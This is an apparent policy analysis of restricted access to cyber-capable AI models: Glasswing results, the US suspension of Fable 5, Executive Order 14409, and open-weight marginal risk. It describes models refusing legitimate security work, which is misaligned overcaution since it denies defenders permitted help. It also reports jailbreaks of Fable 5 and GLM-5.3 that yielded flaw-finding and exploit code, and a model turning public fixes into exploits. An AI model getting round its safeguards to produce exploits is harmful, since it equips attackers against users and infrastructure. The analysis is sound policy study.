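About 62% of the flaws that reviewers checked were as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest are similar, the scan found nearly 3,900 real flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. For flaws of all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance gives 97 confirmed fixes out of 1,596 reports, or about 6%.

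The number of fixes is low partly because many of the reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days to respond. But Anthropic also acknowledges a bottleneck. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix, many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Access to a stronger model doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix the flaws it finds. Companies fixed flaws faster with a public model, Claude Opus 4.7. In three weeks, they used it through a product called Claude Security to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic thinks this went faster mainly because the companies could change the code themselves instead of waiting for volunteers.

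Bruce Schneier, a security expert, took the lack of fixes as a reason for suspicion. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complains that Anthropic withholds details and asks people to trust it, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but secrecy also makes its totals hard to check. Schneier's claim about Mythos is less convincing. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison involves only one other model and two different versions of the browser, but Mozilla made the fixes itself.

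The Firefox case also shows that one search does not find every flaw. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Some may have been in code added after Mozilla used Mythos, while others may have already been there. Mozilla soon began releasing fixes for these too.

OpenAI has also reported that by April its Codex Security tool had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws. In August it reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker extra privileges, but the company was still working on getting them fixed. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 known Linux flaws it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exploit figures measure the models' ability,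 which is as relevant to attackers as to defenders.

Glasswing partners had verified 129,000 flaws by October, according to the blog post *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* (claudenews, 2026), which rightly adds that a verified flaw has not necessarily been fixed. This total may include flaws less serious than the 10,000 reported in May, so the two figures don't necessarily show a thirteenfold increase.

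Even the number of flaws fixed is an imperfect measure of safety. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one. If defenders fix 90 of them, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the other ten is still 65% (1 − 0.9^10), only about a third lower than before.

Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It announced free regular scans for open-source projects, along with engineers who would work on site with operators of critical infrastructure. Ee and Kraprayoon had recommended something similar for hospitals and utilities. In August, Anthropic had already set up a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber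 Defense* (2026).

### Mistakes in both directions

The programmes can fail by refusing honest people or by helping dishonest ones, and there is little data on either. Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its product manager Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would also be routed away from the model. Vetting does not completely remove the problem. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI designed for vetted specialists, failed to complete nearly 43% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work blocked.

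These completion rates do not measure how often a model wrongly refuses. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol should presumably decline many of the requests in the test, because OpenAI knows too little about who is asking. To measure wrongful refusals, someone would have to sample real requests from defenders and decide which deserved an answer.

The delay is short for some people. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. One case is weak evidence of how long other applicants wait. Anthropic's current target for Red Team Access is two weeks, and it says reviews are taking longer because of high demand. A company in the middle of an attack may not be able to wait two weeks, but if it qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that in the meantime.

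The Fable 5 jailbreak is the clearest reported way around the vetting. Anyone who knew it could have used the public version to get dual-use help meant for trusted organisations, without stealing a password or lying on an application. It is unclear how many people knew the method before Anthropic suspended the model.

Approved users can also use a model for attack rather than defence. According to the Center for AI Safety, the *Financial Times* reported that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. The agency would almost certainly pass an identity check. Some people would consider its use legitimate, but Anthropic presented Glasswing as a defensive programme.

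Anthropic's May report on Glasswing and OpenAI's August announcement of the Daybreak tiers contain no figures for rejected applicants, closed accounts or detected misuse. Even those figures would be hard to interpret, because a company that closed ten accounts might have caught all ten malicious users or only ten out of a hundred. The companies could learn more by hiring testers to apply with false credentials and, if approved, make suspicious requests. They could then use the share of testers who got through to estimate how often the checks miss someone.

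## What happened when the US government decided who got access?

OpenAI and Anthropic designed these programmes themselves, but for several weeks in the summer of 2026 the US government also decided who could use their newest models. In May, President Trump backed away from an order on advanced AI because of concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He signed one on June 2. Ten days later, before agencies had set up the voluntary process described in the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

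### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. These agencies also set the threshold at which a model can become a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

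The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Participating developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. Under a scheme like Project Glasswing, the government would get a model first, the chosen companies next and the public last. The order sets no limit on how long the public has to wait after the government's early access ends.

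The threshold depends on what a model can do, and the order mentions neither parameters nor training compute. This avoids most of the problems with compute thresholds. But the test covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but couldn't hack.

Autonomy isn't part of the definition either. De Mooy argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that a growing share of the risk comes from agents that call one another, share memory and use tools. De Mooy would extend the review to whole agentic systems and hold whoever assembles them responsible. The NSA may well run models as agents in its test, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, but the label would still apply only to the model, whatever a customer later connected it to.

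Parts of the order would widen access. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to the Miami Herald.

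The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company objected to the recall of a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
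|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for foreign users; Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected partners use Mythos 5; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
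| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July 8 | News breaks that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| August 3 | An official says the voluntary framework is final; the White House does not publish it |

The US government first restored access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. This makes sense if the government trusted the partners more than it trusted the safeguards. A few vetted companies are easier to watch than the general public, even if they have a more dangerous model.

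OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone. At the administration's request, it first released the model to about 20 government-approved customers, whom it did not name, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

The limited release of GPT-5.6 showed the gap in the order's time limit. The trusted partners had the model by June 26, so the 30-day limit no longer applied. The wait from then until July 8 was only 12 days, but the government could have asked OpenAI to wait three months without exceeding any limit in the order.

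### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the framework on time or nearly so, an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Stan (2026) found in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had seen a preview were mostly big ones, and that open-source developers had largely been left out. A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

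The US government had not published its framework by mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, and apparently still had not by early December. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it let developers share them with other governments. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that by late October a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's dealings with developers.

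### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government has not published its full case against Fable 5, and Anthropic says the June letter gave no details of the security concern. Wingrove and Metz report that officials feared users could get around the model's safeguards.

Anthropic's own statements support much of the argument for the government's intervention. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities. Officials learned of a bypass within three days of the launch and could not be sure it was the only one. They could also restore access to a hosted model later if the alarm proved false, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a power grid.

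David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science advisers, recalled on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Anthropic had asked officials to take the danger seriously, so it was unlikely to have been surprised when they did.

The bypass itself was much less alarming. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and cheaper models.

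Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not already pose. ABC News quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, so agreement from outside the company is useful. However, Stamos works for an AI security company, and he based his conclusion on the analysis without testing Fable 5 himself.

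Their argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. On that measure, the reported bypass added almost nothing. But this does not show that Fable 5 would be harmless without its safeguards, and Anthropic does not believe it would be. Someone might also find a worse bypass later. However, restricting access for that reason would justify restricting every strong model whose safety depends on safeguards. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

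To avoid another such dispute, Anthropic began drafting a way to grade jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with the jailbreak than with existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it unlock?
- How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

The Amazon technique would score very low on the first question and low on the second. It might score higher on the third, since Anthropic describes it as essentially a request to read some code and fix the flaws. A regulator would still have to decide how to combine the scores. Adding the four scores would overstate the danger of a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new, because its ease of use hardly matters.

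Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that good, the shutdown probably added very little security.

### Is using a model an export?

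The Commerce Department relied on its power to tell a particular company confidentially that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this power covers the use of a hosted model. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. Regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

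The legal distinction here is between downloading a model and using it through an API. Someone who hands over a model's weights has probably released the technology, but Anthropic kept the weights and only let people use the model. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules on release within the United States still exclude finished programs.

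The choice of rule was also odd, because the letter cited a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it had the power to impose them.

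### A licence in all but name?

Critics say the government now has a licensing system, regardless of the order's text. Adam Conner makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that after the government forced Anthropic's models offline, no developer could treat a White House request as optional. OpenAI received such a request two weeks later and complied. The administration then gave OpenAI "the green light", in the words of the Axios report that Conner cites.

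The complaint also comes from the other side of American politics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and objects mainly that nobody knows how to get a licence. According to the paper, even the administration did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

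The June directive did not, strictly speaking, contradict the order, although Conner calls it a stark contradiction. The licensing clause says only that nothing in that section of the order authorises a mandatory licence. It does not stop the Commerce Department from using export law, so it never protected developers from the June directive.

Two cases also don't quite amount to a licensing system. The government ordered Anthropic to stop and asked OpenAI to wait, and both restrictions ended within three weeks. But a developer would be reckless to launch a new model without asking the government first, and making developers ask is much of what a licence requirement does in practice.

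Secrecy makes the power easy to abuse. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but an unpublished list would make it hard to detect. People also worry because nobody outside the government can tell whether Anthropic's existing fight with the Pentagon influenced the June directive. The Pentagon had already declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models.

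Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to attach conditions, including disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

### Outside assessors and public criteria

De Mooy also accepts government review in principle, but argues that it doesn't require this much secrecy. For decades, the US government has published the thresholds in its export rules for encryption and computer hardware, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the kinds of cyber ability that trigger a review and keep the test itself secret. Some secrecy is necessary because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to pass or fail them.

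De Mooy also proposes that a model be released by default when the review period ends. To extend the review, the government would have to name the law it was relying on and give reasons. By August, roughly 100 organisations had approved access, but the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. In fact, the order has the NSA set the standard with the Treasury and CISA, so the overlap is only partial. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. The paper also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology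 publish criteria for trusted partners based on what each organisation does.

The assessors would be a good check on technical errors but a weaker one on political favouritism, because the centres depend on the government for their work and the agencies would still make the final decision. Published criteria would help more against favouritism, since a rejected hospital could compare itself with an accepted one.

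### Allies and the European alternative

The directive restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a British hospital or one of Anthropic's own foreign engineers could not. RUSI points out that allies learned they could lose a leading model overnight whenever the US government chose. The timing was especially awkward because Anthropic had just opened Glasswing to more foreign organisations, on the day Trump signed the order. When Mythos 5 came back on June 26, US organisations got access first.

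RUSI expects such episodes to strengthen the case for home-grown models in Europe and to push other countries toward open-weight models, including Chinese ones. European governments were already working on home-grown models before June 12, so the directive was at most one more reason to do so.

The European Union has its own powers to obtain access to models, but they rest on published law. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a general-purpose model, with access to the model itself, and appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to restrict a model's distribution, or to withdraw or recall the model.

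| | June directive | Order 14409 framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Two named models | Models above a classified cyber threshold | General-purpose models |
| What the government can do | Require a licence for foreign users | Test a model early and help choose its first users | Demand information, evaluate a model, ask for its restriction or recall |
| Can a developer read the rule in advance? | No | Only if the government shares it | Yes |

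Published law doesn't settle everything. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and that companies are reluctant to open their models to an office that also regulates them. The best-known European threshold is also a compute figure, with the weaknesses of any such measure. Anyone can read this crude trigger, whereas almost nobody can read the better-aimed American one. A government could adopt a well-aimed trigger and publish it.

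### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed putting the power to restrict models into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with support from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the commerce secretary could suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

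That bar is far lower than the one in OpenAI's safety policy, which starts at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably still not have met the bill's bar, because it added nothing to what Haiku 4.5 can do and so is hard to describe as an imminent catastrophe. The bill would give the government clearer power than export law does, but less freedom to use it.

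The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would give a similar emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. Developers can easily do this with models they host, but it is close to impossible once a model's weights are public.

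Neither bill appears to have become law by December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### What a public threshold would have changed

In the June shutdown, officials restricted Fable 5 because of a reported hole in its safeguards, and then used nationality to decide who could have it. The shutdown was not a trial of capability thresholds, because the classified test wasn't due until August and the Commerce Department did not claim that either model had failed it.

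Several of the worst problems in the episode came from secrecy or haste, and would have been just as bad if the government had restricted models by size. Anthropic received no detailed reasons, and the approved partners had no published criteria to meet. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, yet the government still asked for a limited release. Perhaps officials had a lower threshold, knew something OpenAI did not, or had no threshold at all. A published standard would have let outsiders tell these explanations apart.

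Even if the government published everything, officials would still need a standard for the safeguards, because a test run without them cannot distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. That standard would have to include how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is taken down. The order doesn't mention one. Without it, officials could use a capability threshold to decide which models to examine, but not when to allow public access.

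## What do access restrictions cost, and how long do they last?

Even a published, well-aimed threshold would turn away some honest people, and eventually somebody would publish an open model with the same abilities. Critics of capability-based access therefore argue that a restriction delays patient criminals by a few months and mainly burdens people who meant no harm. They would release a strong agent on the same terms as a small model and put the effort into defence instead. The strength of this argument depends on how much danger a release adds and on what defenders can do with the extra months.

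### Marginal risk in six steps

A release adds little danger if people can already do the same things with other tools, as the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak showed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea of marginal risk to open models. It compares them with closed models and older technology such as web search, and proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk.

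The table applies the steps to two imagined releases. In the first, a developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, and the feared misuse is breaking into company networks. In the second, a developer publishes the weights of another small chat model like Gemma 4 E2B, and the feared misuse is fraud.

| Step | Frontier agent | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Criminal gangs and state hackers attack company networks | Swindlers write scam messages |
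| 2. Existing risk | Skilled groups already break in, some with the help of weaker open models | Swindlers already have templates and many small models |
| 3. Existing defences | Updates, monitoring and security teams, though small organisations have little of these | Spam filters and banks' payment checks |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | Substantial in tests, where open models trail the best closed ones by months; thinner in real crime | Almost none, since an older model would do about as well |
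| 5. Ease of defending against it | Defenders can use the same model to find flaws, but repairs take time | The same filters and checks still apply |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | Whether test networks predict real attacks, and when an equal open model will arrive | Whether somebody trains the model for an unusual, dangerous skill |

Fraud ruins people, but withholding one more small model would not reduce it. The amount of harm scams do therefore hardly affects whether access to the small model should be restricted.

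The frontier agent is harder to judge. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues studied a similar case, the automated search for software flaws, and found a low marginal risk. They knew of no malicious users who had succeeded at it with open models, hackers had long had other automated tools, and defenders could use the models too. They also stated that they were assuming defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The second assumption is uncertain after the jumps in models' hacking ability in 2026. The first is close to the goal of vetted access, so the framework gives critics of restrictions less support than they might expect.

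Critics also cite the finding that six of seven earlier studies of misuse did not complete all the steps. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish on its own that open models increased the risk.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of. A moving baseline can also hide growing risk. If every new open model adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the risk has grown by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). OpenAI avoids this in its safety policy by comparing its models with the tools of 2021, but a fixed baseline counts an ability as a new danger even when anyone can already download it.

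### What official bodies have concluded

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, sent President Biden its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. The report concluded that the evidence showed neither that restrictions on models with downloadable weights were warranted nor that they never would be. It recommended that the government keep measuring the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions work best before an open model has the ability, because the ability may be impossible to remove afterwards.

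That finding is over two years old and concerned much weaker models. Official testers now warn more firmly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI also praised open models for privacy, adaptability and research, and recommended a combination of safeguards, not a ban. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was well behind the strongest closed American models.

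The White House has been more lenient with open models than with closed ones. Its unpublished review framework exempts American open-weight models, according to people familiar with it who spoke to reporters in August (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the government might review open models later if their abilities jump. The exemption makes some sense while open models trail the frontier. But open models would usually call for more caution, because a developer can't withdraw published weights the way it can withdraw a hosted model. If an open model did reach the frontier, a review would be useful only before its weights were published.

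Chinese policy is unsettled too. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing, but also for security and control. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance these goals. The decision matters outside China because the leading open models are Chinese. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, American restrictions would last longer.

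### How far behind are open models?

The gap is shorter for general ability than for hacking.

| What was compared | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Cyber, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cyber, AISI | December 2026 | Broadly unchanged |

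*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general figure. It dates the gap from the first public closed model to reach the score of the best open one. The open leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days before the comparison. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

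The earlier general figure and the October cyber figure come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI's cyber range is wide because the gap differed between its tests. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on short tasks, but on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

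On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. This ability became available to anyone who could run the weights just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted organisations on June 9. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range.

Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a long cyber run would cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. V4-Pro was weaker on the cyber ranges, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one Opus run.

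None of these figures measures exactly how long a restriction lasts. That period starts when defenders first get the restricted model, which may be well before any public release. It ends when someone publishes an equally capable open model, though some attackers will need more time to set that model up.

### What defenders can do with six months

Suppose a developer gives a model to defenders six months before an open model catches up. The defenders find a flaw in the first month, confirm it in the second and write a fix in the third. By the end of the fourth, nearly all users have installed the fix, two months before attackers get the open model. If the process takes a year instead, the flaw is exposed to attackers for six months, half as long as if everyone had received the model at once.

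If a flaw takes time R to repair and the gap is G, exposure falls from R to R − G, or to zero if G is larger than R.

| Time to find, fix and install | Exposure if everyone gets the model at once | Exposure with a six-month gap | Exposure with a four-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | None | 2 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 8 months |
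| Never | Permanent | Permanent, from month six | Permanent, from month four |

In practice, repairs finish at different times. If they finish at an even rate over a year, half are complete when the open model arrives after six months, and the remaining flaws stay exposed for another three months on average. Average exposure across all the flaws is then one and a half months, compared with six months without the head start. A head start can therefore prevent most of the exposure even if it ends before every flaw is repaired.

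The repair has to reach users, though, and a published fix can reveal the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it releases the finished update. For all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, the model used those changes to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computation, and the fastest took 12 hours. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computation. Both browsers now update weekly, which may still be too slow.

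A programme like Glasswing produces thousands of fixes, and each one hints at the flaw it repairs. These hints do little harm while only trusted organisations have a model that can exploit them cheaply. Once an open model can do so, a software company has days to deliver a fix after publishing it.

### When the open model arrived

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) consider the August release the end of the head start from Glasswing. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox experiment supports them on one point, since its testers called the task a security exercise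 and were never refused.

The predicted disaster did not follow at once. Over a month after GLM-5.3 came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, saw little evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. A run of serious flaws and reported hacks that people named "Black October" came next. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely defends his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit also has to get people to visit the malicious page, and that much of the surge in disclosed flaws comes from people trying to fix them.

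Critics of restrictions can point out that a Mythos-like open model was released without causing a collapse. Defenders of staged access can reply that the release followed four or five months of repairs, and nobody can know what would have happened without them. The episode is still evidence against the most alarming forecasts, and against any plan that relies on keeping hacking skills secret for years.

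### Why biology is different

Software makers can repair millions of computers in a week, but immunising people against a new virus takes much longer. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine backed by large trials about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and manufacturers then had to make billions of doses. Vaccine developers also knew which virus they were working on. A model that helps design pathogens might help with a great many different ones, and defenders with a six-month head start wouldn't know which one an attacker would pick.

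For most biological threats, then, staging mainly postpones the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses a published tool for a catastrophic attack. Over ten years the chance is 9.6%, and a six-month delay lowers it only to 9.1%. Halving the yearly chance, perhaps through stricter screening of DNA orders, would lower it to 4.9%. A delay is worth much more if governments use it to build such defences, but the restricted model doesn't build them for governments in the way it finds software flaws.

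Withholding a dangerous biological ability indefinitely makes more sense than releasing it in stages, provided the ability is new. In 2025, OpenAI tested whether its open model gpt-oss would add such an ability. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even that version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High threshold for biological risk. A developer whose fine-tuned model did far better than anything available would have a strong reason to withhold the weights.

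Some hospital devices and factory controllers are exceptions because they never get updates, so a head start protects them only briefly, as it does in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, so the gap in biology may be longer or shorter than six months.

### Who pays for restrictions

Access restrictions hurt small defenders first. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company defended itself with GLM-5.2, an open model it could run immediately without applying to anyone. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That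 is a fair reply about hospitals in general, but restrictions still harm a hospital that wants a strong model and can't get approval.

Access restrictions prevent some independent research. Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal workings, and even AISI relies on open models for some of its safety research. Developers also regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat earlier experiments on them. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have refused to produce. To trace a bias to its origin, researchers need the training data as well as the weights, and many open developers keep that data private.

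Restrictions also concentrate power in the firms and agencies that grant access. A company that hosts the only strong model decides which requests it refuses for every user. Heavy reliance on a few models also creates a technical risk. Kapoor and colleagues compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, two hardware flaws that exposed a huge number of computers because so many used similar processors. If most security teams relied on the same two models, one blind spot could leave all of them open to the same attack.

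Access restrictions may force smaller companies to ask a competitor for permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell security tools, and a start-up that wants to build a rival tool on their strongest models needs their approval. A start-up that builds on downloadable weights doesn't need that approval. It also avoids the cost of training a model, which was about $6 million in computing time even for Meta's Llama 2 family. Downloadable weights do less to address the concentration of the markets for chips and data centres.

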